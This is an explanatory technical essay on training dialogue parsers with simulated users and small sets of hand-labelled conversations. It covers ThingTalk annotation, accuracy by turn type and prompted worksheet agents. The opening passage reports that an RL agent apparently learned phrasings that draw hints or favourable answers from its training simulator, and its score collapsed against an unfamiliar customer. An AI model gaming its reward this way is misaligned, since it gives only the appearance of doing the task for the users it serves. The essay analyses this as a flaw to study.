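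During training, the agent whose simulated customer ran at low temperature, and so behaved more predictably, earned higher rewards and improved faster than the agent whose customer ran at temperature 1.0. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on *τ²-Bench*. The low-temperature agent kept its high scores throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, as it had in training, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer its retail score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent remained stable or continued to improve with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook it.

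The reward in these experiments depends on the state of the database, so an agent can't earn it just by sounding convincing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent instead learns phrasings that get extra hints or favourable answers from one simulator. That is plausible, since the decline appeared only with the unfamiliar customer, but they don't identify any such phrasings. They show the results as curves without stating the scores, and the comparison covers only one agent model and one unfamiliar customer.

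The finding also bears on the paper's main result. Its best agent completed 79.5% of the *τ²-Bench* tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer in both training and testing. Training at temperature 1.0 should have reduced the overfitting, but testing with the same customer did not reveal the problem in the low-temperature agent.

A higher temperature mostly varies how the simulated customer phrases its requests, and perhaps their order, but does nothing to make the customer drop one. Zeng and colleagues call a higher temperature only an initial step and propose using several different language models as customers, with varied personas and random interruptions.

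## How does few-shot annotation extend the training data?

Campagna and colleagues labelled 168 real Wizard-of-Oz dialogues by hand to cover turns that their simulator never produces. They trained the parser on these after it had learned from the simulated dialogues. This only works if the formal language used for the labels can express things the simulated user never does.

### What an annotator writes

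Each user turn gets a *user state*, which is its meaning in ThingTalk. A user state starts with a dialogue act for the general kind of move, and usually continues with one or more statements that a computer can execute. Lam, Campagna and colleagues (2022), in *ThingTalk*, give every statement the form

$$q \Rightarrow a$$

where *q* is a database query and *a* is an action with outside effects, such as a reservation. The results of the query feed into the action. "Play songs by Adele", for example, becomes a search for songs with Adele as the artist, followed by a command to play what the search returns. Either half can be missing.

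The *agent state* does the same for the system's turn, recording the system's move, such as offering a restaurant or asking for a day, and any results. The *formal dialogue* is a running summary of both sides. It contains the requests the system has executed, their results, and any request that still lacks details. The parser reads this summary and the user's latest sentence, but not the earlier sentences.

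Take the user who has asked for a restaurant reservation and hears "What day and time?" The formal dialogue now contains a pending reservation with those two values missing. In simplified notation, an annotator would label two possible replies like this:

| The user's reply | User state |
|---|---|
| "At 17:30 on Friday." | Execute: reserve (restaurant = the chosen one, day = Friday, time = 17:30) |
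| "Nevermind. Not at this time," with a request for the Holiday Inn's postcode | Execute: postcode of the hotel named "Holiday Inn Cambridge" |

The second label drops the reservation by leaving it out. This follows Lam and colleagues' general rule that the dialogue state doesn't represent abandoned queries.

This convention makes off-script turns fairly easy to write down. The label describes what the user now wants, so the language doesn't need a special symbol for each way a user can arrive at a request. A multidomain turn gets two statements, one for the table at Royal Spice and one for the hotel search. If the user gives eager parameters ("It's for four people, Friday at seven"), they go into a reservation that has no restaurant yet.

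The convention also requires the annotator to decide what the user meant when she was vague. If she had replied "Actually, is there a Holiday Inn in Cambridge?", the annotator would have to judge whether she still wanted the restaurant, and two careful annotators might disagree.

Lam and colleagues concede that ThingTalk is hard to annotate. Experts had to label the wizard's turns and the results as well as the user's turns, since all of these form the context for the next sentence. Software catches some of their mistakes by checking types and requiring every number or name in a label to appear in the sentence or the context. The type check would have rejected "Thursday" as a departure time, which is one of the errors in MultiWOZ's original labels. But the software can't detect when an annotator has carried forward a reservation that the user meant to drop.

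### What slot-value pairs leave out

MultiWOZ's original labels record the user's wishes as slot-value pairs, such as food = Indian and price = cheap. Each pair states that a slot equals a value, and all the pairs have to hold at once. Some ordinary requests don't fit this format:

- A user who would like Indian or Thai food names two values for one slot. Recording only one loses half of the request, while recording both would describe a restaurant that is Indian and Thai at the same time.
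- A user who will stay anywhere but the centre gives a value to avoid, and a pair can only give a value to match. Listing all the other areas doesn't help, because that list needs an "or".
- A user who wants the cheapest hotel isn't asking for price = cheap. There may be ten cheap hotels or none, and the system has to rank them by price and take the first.

ThingTalk borrows its queries from databases, so it can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and it can sort results. Lam and colleagues write a request for the three closest Chinese restaurants as

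`sort(distance(geo, here) asc of @Yelp.Restaurant(), contains(cuisines, "Chinese"))[1:3]`

This query filters the restaurant table for Chinese cuisine, sorts the results by distance from the user, and returns the first three. A developer could add special values to a slot-based system for cases like these, but would then have to write code to interpret each value, whereas the agent can execute a ThingTalk query directly.

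A language as flexible as ThingTalk usually offers several ways to write the same request, such as listing its conditions in a different order. ThingTalk's tools convert every program to one standard form, so requests with the same meaning get the same text. This helps training because the loss compares the parser's output with one exact answer and would otherwise penalise an equally correct one. It also lets software check whether a paraphrase has kept the original meaning by comparing the two programs as strings.

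Some designers prefer to record the user's change instead of the full request. SMCalFlow, a format from the company Semantic Machines, has a "revise" operator that edits an earlier request. Lam and colleagues object that several edits can produce the same result, so the parser has no single correct answer to learn. The SMCalFlow team reported no measurable difference between the two styles on MultiWOZ. On SMCalFlow's own dataset, the full-request style, which is closer to ThingTalk, scored 5% lower. That dataset was designed around the edit operators, so it isn't a neutral test, but neither result shows that writing out the full request makes a parser more accurate.

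### Three functions that share one format

Campagna and colleagues build their system from three functions:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The formal dialogue so far and the user's sentence | The user state |
| Agent | The formal dialogue, including the new user state | The agent state and a reply in words |
| Sim (the user simulator) | The formal dialogue, including the latest agent state | A possible next user state and a sentence that expresses it |

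Sim and Agent generate training data by taking turns in a dialogue, with simulated results in place of real API calls. Each of Sim's turns is a complete training example, containing the dialogue so far, Sim's sentence and the correct user state. In deployment, a person replaces Sim and supplies only the sentence, so the parser has to infer the user state.

A hand-labelled turn has the same three items as a simulated one, so the parser can train on both simulated and real dialogues without converting either. In a hand-labelled turn, the sentence comes from a real user and the user state comes from an annotator.

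However, the three functions differ in range. Sim is a state machine, and each of its transitions permits one kind of move at a certain point in the dialogue. The paper gives two counts of these transitions for the user, 43 and 54, and two for the agent, 20 and 24. With either count, the simulated user can make only the moves its transitions permit.

The agent can respond to much more than the simulator can generate, because it executes any valid ThingTalk the parser produces. For example, it runs a postcode query the same way whether or not the user has just dropped a reservation. Annotators can also express nearly every turn in ThingTalk, which could represent 97.7% of the turns in the MultiWOZ test set, whereas the simulator could generate 85.2% of the validation turns. These are different sets of dialogues, but a gap of more than twelve points is too large to be due to sampling.

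Lam and colleagues say that ThingTalk can't represent some turns mainly because crowd workers made mistakes or requests fell outside the domains. The wizards probably made most of the mistakes, since ThingTalk can represent nearly all of the users' utterances.

When a user abandons a booking, neither the language nor the agent needs a new feature. The parser only has to produce the right statement, and a few labelled examples can teach it to do that. The 97.7% figure measures only what annotators could write down. The agent might still reply poorly in some of those situations, because its choice of what to say next also follows a fixed list of moves.

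### The training sequence

The parser starts as the pre-trained language model BART, in its Large version. Campagna and colleagues then train it on progressively more realistic material:

1. Sim and Agent generate 968,007 dialogues. The sentences come from templates, most of which don't depend on the domain. The template for "at least", for example, produces "hotter than" for temperatures and "farther than" for distances.
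2. Another model paraphrases the simulated sentences, and only the paraphrases that pass the parser's check of their meaning stay in the training set.
3. The parser then trains on the 168 hand-labelled dialogues, which contain 1,061 turns.
4. Finally, the parser labels 8,420 unannotated dialogues by itself and trains on its own labels. This is called self-training.

The whole sequence takes about 22 hours of computing. The 168 dialogues are about 2% of the usual MultiWOZ training set.

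Training on the real dialogues separately matters because the simulated dialogues outnumber them by about 5,800 to one. If Campagna and colleagues had mixed all the dialogues together and sampled them uniformly, the real ones would have contributed almost nothing to the average loss, even if the parser handled them badly. In a separate stage, every update comes from a real dialogue. The parser has already learned ThingTalk's grammar and the common moves from the simulated data, so the real examples can mostly correct the tendencies it picked up there.

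These 168 dialogues contain 1,061 turns. If off-script turns are as common in them as in the 265 dialogues that Campagna and colleagues compared with the simulator, where the rate was 14.7%, they provide about 156 off-script examples. These would include about 42 domain switches, 10 turns with eager parameters, 8 multidomain turns and 5 abandoned transactions. Five examples is very few for a behaviour that can occur with any restaurant, hotel or train, in any wording. The method relies on the parser combining them with what it learned in pre-training about how people cancel things.

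The largest group, at about 67 examples, would be unknown agent states, which should be rare in deployment. So over 40% of the off-script examples probably prepare the parser more for MultiWOZ's wizards than for future customers. They may still teach the parser not to copy the pending request blindly, but a sample of conversations with the actual agent would make better use of the annotators' time.

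Self-training adds about fifty times as many real dialogues as the annotators labelled. It exposes the parser to real wording and sequences of moves, in roughly their natural proportions. But the parser produces the labels for these dialogues, so if it labels a vague change of mind as a continued booking, it then trains on that mistake and may become more confident in it. Self-training can extend what the parser learned from the 168 dialogues to similar cases, but it can't correct the label for a move that the parser consistently mislabels.

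### Why not add the missing moves to the simulator?

Once Campagna and colleagues knew which moves their simulator lacked, they could have added them and automatically generated thousands of examples of each. They annotated instead, arguing that real users have too many rare patterns to list and that simulating rare patterns would distort the distribution of the training data.

The number of patterns is an obstacle, but the paper's own figures suggest it is smaller than it first appears. Only 2.2% of all turns were off-script and fell outside the five named classes. The state machine is also independent of the domain, so a developer could cover domain switches without writing a separate rule for each pair of domains. But a class can contain several patterns. A user can switch domains in reply to an offer, a question or a request for confirmation, and each case needs a transition and some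 natural sentences. Unknown agent states are a bigger obstacle, because simulating them would require the agent to imitate human wizards in ways its designers don't want in deployment.

The distortion argument follows from how a parser weighs evidence. In the earlier illustration, 1% of users abandoned the booking, and words 50 times likelier from them than from the others gave a 34% probability of abandonment. Suppose a developer adds abandonment to the simulator and lets 10% of simulated users do it:

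$$\frac{50 \times 0.10}{50 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.90} \approx 0.85$$

The parser would now be 85% sure that the user had abandoned the booking, and would drop reservations that about two-thirds of these users still wanted. This is the opposite of the error caused by a simulator that never abandons a booking. Real dialogues avoid this trade-off because they contain each behaviour about as often as people do it.

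A developer can set the simulator's rates to match reality only if she knows them, and the rates of moves as rare as abandoned transactions are hard to measure. Hand annotation leaves the same uncertainty, since a random sample of 168 dialogues could easily contain two abandoned transactions or ten. The two methods can also be combined. A small labelled set can show which moves are missing and roughly how common they are, and a simulator can then generate more of them. Both of the original arguments depend on how large a drawback is, which only experiments can settle.

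Cost also depends on how many applications a developer plans to build. She can reuse a domain-independent state machine for a new service by describing the service's database and APIs, but annotating data for that service requires real conversations about it and people who can write ThingTalk.

### Examples in a prompt

The Stanford group behind ThingTalk has since built agents that need neither a simulator nor fine-tuning. In *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the parser is a large language model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a few worked examples in its prompt.

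The developer describes each task in a worksheet, a form that lists the information to collect and the action to take once the form is complete. Stanford's *CS 224V Assignment 2* (2025) uses ride booking as an example. The agent needs a departure point, a destination and a time, and should then call the booking API. The worksheet doesn't specify an order, so a user can give the time first or change the departure city halfway through.

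At each turn, the parser's prompt contains the available worksheets, the current state of any forms in progress, the agent's last move and the latest exchange. It also contains some written guidelines and the developer's examples. In one example, the agent has asked how many units a student wants to take for a course called CS 224C, and she answers that she would take three. The correct output is a single line of Python:

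`course.course_num_units=3`

An ordinary program then executes this line and determines what the agent should do. It answers any question the user asked, asks for any confirmation the developer requires, runs completed tasks, and requests the first missing detail. A second call to the language model turns the program's output into a reply. The design is similar to the earlier system's, with a parser that produces formal statements and a program that acts on them, but it does not use Sim.

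The ThingTalk parser rewrites the whole pending request, while the new parser outputs only the edit. Lam and colleagues had argued against outputting edits because different edits can produce the same result, which matters when a model learns by matching one exact answer. It probably matters less for a prompted model, because the agent executes the output and any edit that leads to the right state works.

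The worksheet system also handles abandoned tasks differently from ThingTalk, where leaving a reservation out of the user state is enough to drop it. The worksheet system keeps every task the user has started, and its program keeps asking for missing details until the task is complete or something closes it. A developer can write a rule that closes a worksheet, for instance when the user declines to confirm a support ticket. The published guidelines for the parser don't mention cancelling, though a developer could add an example that shows it. In one sample conversation, a student asks several questions about computer science courses, and the agent ends almost every answer by asking again which courses she wants to take. This is harmless for a student who plans to enrol, but it would irritate someone who had decided not to.

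The examples serve a narrower purpose than the 168 annotated dialogues, which were needed to correct a bias from training on a million simulated ones. A prompted model wasn't trained on those simulated dialogues, so it doesn't have that bias, and its predictions about users come from its general training. Joshi and colleagues say the examples are meant to teach worksheet syntax and the meaning of domain terms. They expect the choice of examples to affect performance, but they don't report how much, or how accuracy changes with the number of examples. They suggest collecting a larger set of examples and selecting the relevant ones for each user message.

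A few annotated examples can be enough on some tests. *Evaluation of Task-Oriented Agents*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Lam and Joshi, reports that the worksheet agent's parser had three examples in its prompt for STARv2, a Wizard-of-Oz benchmark. AnyTOD, the best earlier system, used a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 6,000. The worksheet agent was better at choosing the next action, leading by 17.5 points in banking, 20.5 in trip directions and 6.4 in trivia. But these scores depend on the agent's policy as well as its parser. GPT-4 Turbo without worksheets trailed the best versions of AnyTOD in all three domains, so the developer's explicit rules probably contributed more to the lead than the three examples did.

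Joshi and colleagues also tested the system with 62 people, who tried to book a restaurant, submit a support ticket or enrol in courses. Participants reached their goal in 82.8% of conversations with the worksheet agent and in 21.8% with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which called the same services directly. Each combination of agent and task had only about ten participants, but the gap is too large to be chance. It's less clear how much of it would remain with newer models.

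In that study, the parser got 91.4% of its choices right. This score isn't comparable with the ThingTalk parser's turn accuracy, because Joshi and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct API call, database query or field. Some of the errors look familiar. In the ticket task, 14% of the errors occurred because the parser changed an existing worksheet when it should have started a new one, and another 21% because the user refused to provide a required detail and the agent couldn't continue.

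Prompting avoids a lot of work before deployment but adds a small amount of processing to every turn. For each reply, the agent calls a language model twice, once for parsing, which takes about 1.1 seconds on average, and once for the response, which takes about 4.3 seconds. The prompt includes all the worksheets, so it gets longer as the application grows. Accuracy fell slightly when the number of worksheets rose from two to seven, and Joshi and colleagues think an agent with more than twenty would need a separate step to select the relevant ones.

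Lam and Joshi now criticise the kind of data that the 168 dialogues came from. They say that Wizard-of-Oz benchmarks contain few "unhappy paths", such as users who change their answers, and that the benchmarks' annotations are worse than a language model's. They propose student research projects on the difficulty of writing a complete worksheet. One would use real conversations to find out what a worksheet should contain, and another would use simulated conversations to find out what an agent is missing.

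## How much does a small annotated set repair?

Campagna and colleagues halved their parser's error rate by adding 168 hand-labelled dialogues, only 2% of the usual training data, to the simulated ones. It's less clear how much of the improvement came from off-script turns, because they published accuracy by class only for a parser that had already trained on the real dialogues. That parser still got most turns wrong in two of the off-script classes.

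### What each kind of training data adds

Campagna and colleagues trained several versions of the parser and tested each on their validation set of 265 real dialogues:

| Training data | Turn accuracy | Dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated dialogues | 61.8% | 29.1% |
| Simulated dialogues and paraphrases | 61.9% | 29.5% |
| 168 real dialogues | 75.6% | 41.8% |
| Simulated dialogues, paraphrases and 168 real dialogues | 81.0% | 50.9% |
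| All of these, plus self-training | 81.4% | 51.9% |

A parser trained on only the 168 real dialogues was about 14 points more accurate than one trained on almost a million simulated ones. Adding the real dialogues to the simulated and paraphrased data raised turn accuracy by 19.1 points, or about 300 more correct turns out of 1,582. Adding simulated data to the real dialogues raised accuracy by only 5.4 points, probably because both sources cover the same common moves.

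The real dialogues had an advantage in this comparison because the 168 training dialogues and the 265 validation dialogues come from the same part of MultiWOZ. They share a task generator, a pool of crowd workers and the wizards' habits. A developer who labels conversations from her own service gets a similar match, but only once the service has users. Before launch, she would have to label conversations from somewhere else, and the gain would probably be smaller.

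Self-training added 0.4 points on the validation set, or about six turns, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Campagna and colleagues also used this set to choose which checkpoint to keep after each training stage, which makes small differences on it even less reliable.

They tried only one sample of 168 dialogues, so their results don't show how accuracy grows with the number of labelled dialogues or how much it depends on which dialogues are in the sample.

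### From single turns to whole dialogues

On the test set, the fully trained parser got 79.2% of turns right and had a dialogue accuracy of 44.1%. A version trained only on the 168 real dialogues scored 73.7% and 35.7%. The simulated data, with the self-training that followed, therefore still improved turn accuracy on new dialogues by 5.5 points. That is about 400 more correct turns out of 7,271, far too many to be chance.

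Campagna and colleagues give no test score for a parser trained only on simulated data, so the 19.1-point gain is measured on the validation set. They had used that set to refine the simulator, which probably inflates the simulated-only parser's score there. The gain from adding real examples might be slightly larger on new dialogues.

Dialogue accuracy fell from 51.9% on the validation set to 44.1% on the test set. Part of the reason is that the test dialogues are longer, with 7.3 user turns on average compared with 6.0, so there are more chances for an early mistake to disqualify later turns. Suppose the parser has the same chance *p* of getting each turn right, and its errors are independent. Over a dialogue of *n* turns, dialogue accuracy is then

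$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{n\,(1-p)}$$

This gives about 52% for the validation set and 43% for the test set, both close to the published figures. If the parser had kept its validation accuracy of 81.4% per turn on the longer test dialogues, the formula would give about 47%. Length therefore explains slightly more than half of the drop.

By the same reasoning, the parser would get through an entire test dialogue without an error only about 18% of the time. Exact match is a strict standard, though. Under a looser measure that ignores comparison operators, the dialogue act and which details the user asked for, the parser filled in the right slot values in 87.5% of test turns. Some of the errors that this measure ignores would matter to a user. If she asks for a hotel's postcode and the parser doesn't register the question, she won't get her answer.

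Campagna and colleagues labelled both the 168 dialogues and the test set, so the parser might have improved partly by learning their labelling habits. Those habits can't easily explain why it also improved on the older MultiWOZ 2.1 labels, which follow different conventions and have different slot values in 83% of turns. On those labels, dialogue accuracy for slots alone was 25.2% after training on simulated and paraphrased data, and 37.3% for the parser trained on the new annotations.

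TRADE, a state-tracking model trained on the full set of MultiWOZ 2.1 labels, also scored 37.3%. A variant of Campagna and colleagues' own parser scored 45.6% after training on those labels, and STAR scored 49.9%. The few-shot parser had learned other conventions, which put it at a disadvantage, so the comparison probably understates how close it comes to full supervision.

### Accuracy on each kind of turn

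The scores by class are the best available evidence about off-script turns. In the table below, the percentages in the second column come from Campagna and colleagues, except the one for "other" turns, which is calculated from the rest by subtraction. The counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which show the uncertainty of a proportion in a small sample.

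| Kind of turn | Accuracy | Correct turns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-simulation, same context and meaning as a training example | 93.1% | 228 of 245 | 89–96% |
| Other in-simulation turns | 82.4% | 909 of 1,103 | 80–85% |
| All off-script turns | 62.7% | 146 of 233 | 56–69% |
| – Domain switch | 84.0% | 53 of 63 | 73–91% |
| – Eager parameters | 73.3% | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| – Unknown agent state | 66.0% | 66 of 100 | 56–75% |
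| – Abandoned transaction | 25.0% | 2 of 8 | 7–59% |
| – Multidomain turn | 16.7% | 2 of 12 | 5–45% |
| – Other off-script turns | about 34% | 12 of 35 | 21–51% |

The 25% accuracy on abandoned transactions is two correct turns out of eight. Two more correct turns would have raised the published figure to 50%. The intervals also treat turns as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

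The accuracy for each rare class is very uncertain, but the gap between the easier and harder classes is too wide to be explained by sampling error. The parser got 64 of 78 turns right for domain switches and eager parameters combined, and 4 of 20 for abandoned transactions and multidomain turns combined.

Campagna and colleagues say the two scores are low because these turns are also rare in the few-shot training data. That is probably part of the explanation, since that set contained an estimated 42 domain switches but only 5 abandoned transactions.

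Rarity doesn't explain all of the parser's errors, though. The few-shot set probably contains nearly as many multidomain turns as turns with eager parameters, but on the validation set the parser got 11 of 15 eager-parameter turns right and only 2 of 12 multidomain turns. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The form of the correct answer may matter as much as the number of examples. When a user gives eager parameters, the parser has to output a reservation with some details missing, much like reservations in the simulated data. A user who switches domains during a search usually leaves no unfinished reservation, so the parser only has to output an ordinary query for the new domain. For a multidomain turn, it must combine requests from two domains in one answer, which it never had to do in simulation. For an abandoned transaction, it must leave out a pending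 reservation that it had always copied before. This explanation fits the scores, but confirming it would require a list of the parser's mistakes.

The 35 "other" turns deserve more attention than they usually get. If the named classes don't overlap, these turns account for about 23 of the 87 off-script errors, compared with 16 for the two worst named classes, abandoned transactions and multidomain turns, combined. The low accuracy on "other" turns lends some support to Campagna and colleagues' argument that real users have too many rare patterns to list.

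Off-script turns make up 14.7% of the validation set and about 29% of the parser's errors. The other 71% of errors occur on turns that the simulator could have generated, where accuracy is 82.4%. Matching that accuracy on off-script turns would raise overall turn accuracy by only about 3 points. To raise the average score, it is probably better to work on ordinary turns first.

However, an average weights all errors equally. When the parser misses that a user has abandoned a transaction, the agent at best asks again for a day and time the user no longer wants to give. At worst, if it already has all the details it needs, it makes a reservation the user doesn't want.

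### How much of the gain came from off-script turns?

At least half of the 19.1-point gain over the simulated-only parser came from turns that the simulator could already generate. Off-script turns made up 14.7% of all turns, and the parser trained with the 168 dialogues got 62.7% of them right, which is 9.2% of all turns. Off-script turns could therefore account for at most 9.2 points of the gain, even if the simulated-only parser had got every one of them wrong. Its off-script accuracy wasn't published, so we can't tell how much the 168 dialogues improved it.

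At the other extreme, the simulated-only parser might already have got 62.7% of off-script turns right. Its accuracy on in-simulation turns would then have been

$$\frac{61.9 - 9.2}{85.2} \approx 62\%$$

In that case, the real dialogues would not have helped with off-script turns. This is arithmetically possible but hard to believe, because a million simulated dialogues would have made the parser no better at simulated situations than at unfamiliar ones. The truth is probably between these extremes. For example, if the earlier parser got 30% of off-script turns right, those turns would account for about 4.8 points, or a quarter of the gain.

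So the real dialogues also greatly improved performance on in-simulation turns. They contain real users' wording, and the automatic paraphrases don't seem to have been a substitute for it. They also show how annotators labelled borderline cases and how often users make each move, whereas Campagna and colleagues designed the simulated data to cover every combination of slots. Any of these could affect the average score more than the 156 or so off-script examples.

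Two fairly easy experiments would separate the effects, but Campagna and colleagues report neither. The first is to score the simulated-only parser by class. The second is to remove the off-script turns from the 168 dialogues and retrain the parser. Any accuracy it then lost on off-script turns would come from missing those examples.

### Learning a combination from a counted handful

Another dataset, SMCalFlow-CS, shows more directly how accuracy depends on the number of examples. Yin, Fang and colleagues (2021) built it from SMCalFlow, the calendar dialogues from Semantic Machines, in *Compositional Generalization for Neural Semantic Parsing via Span-level Supervised Attention*. Some requests create events, such as "Schedule a meeting with Adam", and others ask about an organisation, such as "Who's on Adam's team?" The hard requests combine both kinds, as in "Add meeting with Adam and his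 team".

The parser trains on 25,404 requests that need only one of the skills, plus a small, fixed number that need both. Yin and colleagues then test it on new requests of each kind. They considered the task too hard without any combined requests in training, because these contain phrases and program structures that never appear in single-skill requests.

The basic parser got about 83% of single-skill requests right however many examples it had. On combined requests, its accuracy rose from 33.6% with 16 examples to 71.3% with 128, still below its single-skill accuracy. Each doubling of the examples helped less than the one before, adding about 20 points, then 11, then 7.

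With 32 examples, the result varied by about 10 points either way across five random seeds. Campagna and colleagues' few-shot set would have contained only about 8 multidomain turns, so luck in training, as well as in testing, could easily have affected the accuracy of 2 in 12.

Yin and colleagues also found a way to get more from the same examples. Their parser uses attention to weight the input words as it generates each part of the program. They added a training signal that shifts this weight towards the phrase each part comes from, such as "with my manager" for the attendee of a meeting. Software finds these matches automatically, so the method needs no extra labelling. It added about 13 points with 16 examples but only 3 with 128.

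Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, took another route to the same goal. From the training examples, their software learns a grammar that pairs fragments of sentences with fragments of programs. It then recombines the fragments into 100,000 new examples, and a pre-trained model called T5 trains on a balanced mixture of original and new ones. This raised accuracy at every size they tried:

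| Combined examples in training | Yin and colleagues, basic | With attention training | Qiu and colleagues, T5 | With recombined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| 16 | 33.6% | 46.8% | 44.7% | 61.4% |
| 32 | 53.5% | 61.7% | 59.0% | 70.4% |
| 64 | 64.2% | 66.9% | – | – |
| 128 | 71.3% | 74.3% | – | – |

T5 did better with 16 examples and recombined data than with 32 examples alone. It lost about one point on single-skill requests, and Qiu and colleagues think ambiguity in those requests may be partly responsible.

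They also split the combined test requests by whether the learned grammar could parse them, which is close to the distinction between in-simulation and off-script turns. With 8 examples, the grammar covered only 6.6% of these requests. The recombined data raised T5's accuracy from 52.3% to 72.7% on the covered requests and from 33.4% to 50.1% on the rest. So generated data can help a model with requests that the generator can't produce.

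This is encouraging for simulation, but unlike the state machine in Campagna and colleagues' MultiWOZ experiment, the grammar learns from the combined examples, so it can generate more requests that mix the two skills. The state machine didn't learn from the 168 real dialogues and never produced a multidomain turn.

SMCalFlow-CS also only partly matches the off-script turns in MultiWOZ. Its combined requests nest one skill inside the other, because the system must look up the manager to invite her. A MultiWOZ user who books a table and also asks for a hotel makes two separate requests, which may be easier to combine. Every SMCalFlow-CS request is a single turn with no earlier dialogue, so the dataset can't show how many examples a parser needs to recognise an abandoned transaction.

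Yin and colleagues also chose their examples more carefully than a random sample would. They redrew the set until it covered a list of common phrasings, such as "with my manager" and "with Tom's reports". With random sampling, even the number of examples is hard to guarantee. At the rates in the validation set, and with about 6.3 turns per dialogue, annotators would need to label roughly this many dialogues:

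| Examples wanted | Multidomain turns (0.8% of turns) | Abandoned transactions (0.5% of turns) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 320 dialogues | about 500 dialogues |
| 128 | about 2,500 dialogues | about 4,100 dialogues |

The last figure is almost half of the MultiWOZ training set, so covering the rarest moves well through random annotation requires a large labelled set. A developer could instead search unlabelled conversations for likely cases, such as replies containing "never mind", and label only those. That would greatly reduce the work but miss users who drop a booking without saying so, who are probably harder to parse.

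### Practice conversations on top of a few real ones

Two other groups studied how much a small set of real conversations helps when the system is also trained with a simulated user. Their results roughly agree with those of Campagna and colleagues on the average benefit, but their training methods do little to make the simulated user go off script.

Chen, Crook and Roller (2021), in *Teaching Models new APIs*, started with a BART model trained on eight task-oriented dialogue datasets and tested it on four domains absent from all of them. In their simulations, one model played both the user and the assistant. The simulated user received an API call as its goal, and the assistant had to work out that call from the conversation. They kept the conversations in which the assistant succeeded, trained the model on them, and repeated the process.

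They also added real conversations in some versions, choosing eight per round from the tasks on which the model was doing worst. After four rounds, it had 32. On new conversations, the results were:

| Data for the new domains | Turns with the right API call, or rightly none | Success with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| 32 real conversations, chosen at random | 85.2% | 14.0% |
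| Simulated conversations | 86.0% | 77.9% |
| Simulated conversations and 32 selected real ones | 91.1% | 79.9% |
| The full set of real conversations | 97.3% | 76.9% |

The first column starts high because most turns need no API call, so a model that never made one would score about 71%. Full supervision gains 20.3 points over the starting 77.0%, compared with 8.2 for the 32 random conversations, 9.0 for simulation and 14.1 for the combination. The gains from real and simulated data overlap much less here than in the MultiWOZ experiment, though part of the combined gain may come from choosing the conversations well. The method also needed more than 32 labelled conversations, because Chen and colleagues added eight more real ones per round to the validation data.

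The second column is a poor guide to real use. The fully supervised model chose API calls much more accurately than the one with 32 conversations, yet its success rate was slightly lower. Each model talked to a simulated user with the same training, so the two could converge on easy dialogues. Chen and colleagues found that most of the dialogues had become simple questionnaires and that the simulated user had learned to state its requests as plainly as possible.

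The selection rule also tends to exclude off-script behaviour. A conversation counts as successful only if the assistant makes the API call that was the simulated user's goal. If the user abandoned the request halfway, the conversation would fail and never enter the training data, though some domain switches could pass the filter.

Human judges did not clearly favour adding the 32 real conversations. They preferred the model trained on both real and simulated conversations to the one trained only on simulated conversations in just 46% of comparisons, though they preferred it to the one trained only on real conversations in 67%. The judges read dialogues between two models and couldn't see the API calls, so they may have missed many of the errors that the real conversations had corrected.

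In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a dialogue system and a user simulator on most of the MultiWOZ domains. They adapted both models to a new domain with 300 real dialogues, then trained them further by reinforcement learning as the two interacted. In a second experiment, they first trained both models on single-domain dialogues, then adapted them to a particular combination of domains with 100 real dialogues before the same kind of reinforcement learning.

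The score in these experiments is half the sum of two rates (how often the system finds the right place or train, and how often it also answers all of the user's questions) plus BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. Averaged over the test domains or combinations, it rose as follows:

| Training stage | New domain | New combination of domains |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 36.6 | 34.0 |
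| After the real dialogues | 66.9 | 53.9 |
| After practice with the simulated user | 73.5 | 58.0 |

About four-fifths of each improvement came from the real dialogues. But they were added first, and the first source usually gets credit for gains that either source could have produced. In Campagna and colleagues' results, simulation accounts for over three-quarters of the final 81.0% if it is added first, but only 5.4 points if it is added second.

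The second experiment is relevant to domain switches because a system trained only on single-domain dialogues has never had to move between domains. Fine-tuning on 100 dialogues helped a lot. Combinations of three domains remained difficult, though, with final scores between 43 and 49, compared with 65 to 78 for combinations of two. Some of that gap is unavoidable because a longer task has more ways to fail. Most MultiWOZ users finish with one domain before moving to the next, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a system handles users who switch partway through one.

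In the new-domain experiment, practice exposed the system to 1,425 distinct dialogue states, compared with 614 in the real dialogues. But Tseng and colleagues also trained the simulated user. They rewarded it for giving new information, asking a new question or answering the system correctly, and penalised it for anything else, so it would be penalised for saying only "never mind".

In one version of the new-domain experiment, practice cut the simulated user's rate of unanswered questions from 47% to 33%. Many of those missing answers were probably mistakes by a poorly trained simulator. But real users sometimes ignore questions too, and this reward does little to train the simulator to do the same.

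### A few examples in the prompt

A developer can also put the examples in a language model's prompt, as the worksheet system does. The prompt has limited space, so there must be a way to choose which examples to include.

For SMCalFlow-CS, one way to handle the rare requests that combine two skills is to include all the available ones in every prompt, because only they show how to join the skills. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) tests this with sets of 8, 16 or 32 combined requests, and a retriever fills the remaining space with single-skill examples. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (2022) also tests models with no combined requests. Reserving space for these requests plays a similar role to Campagna and colleagues' separate training stage for real dialogues, since common examples can't crowd out the rare ones.

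In whole dialogues, it's harder to tell in advance which examples a model will need. *Constructing Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems with Limited Resources* (Qian, 2024) studies state tracking with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. The system retrieves labelled examples that resemble the current conversation, and a filter removes sentences that seem irrelevant so that more examples fit. Qian first trains the model to learn from prompts using other dialogue data, which is meant to make it less sensitive to their wording.

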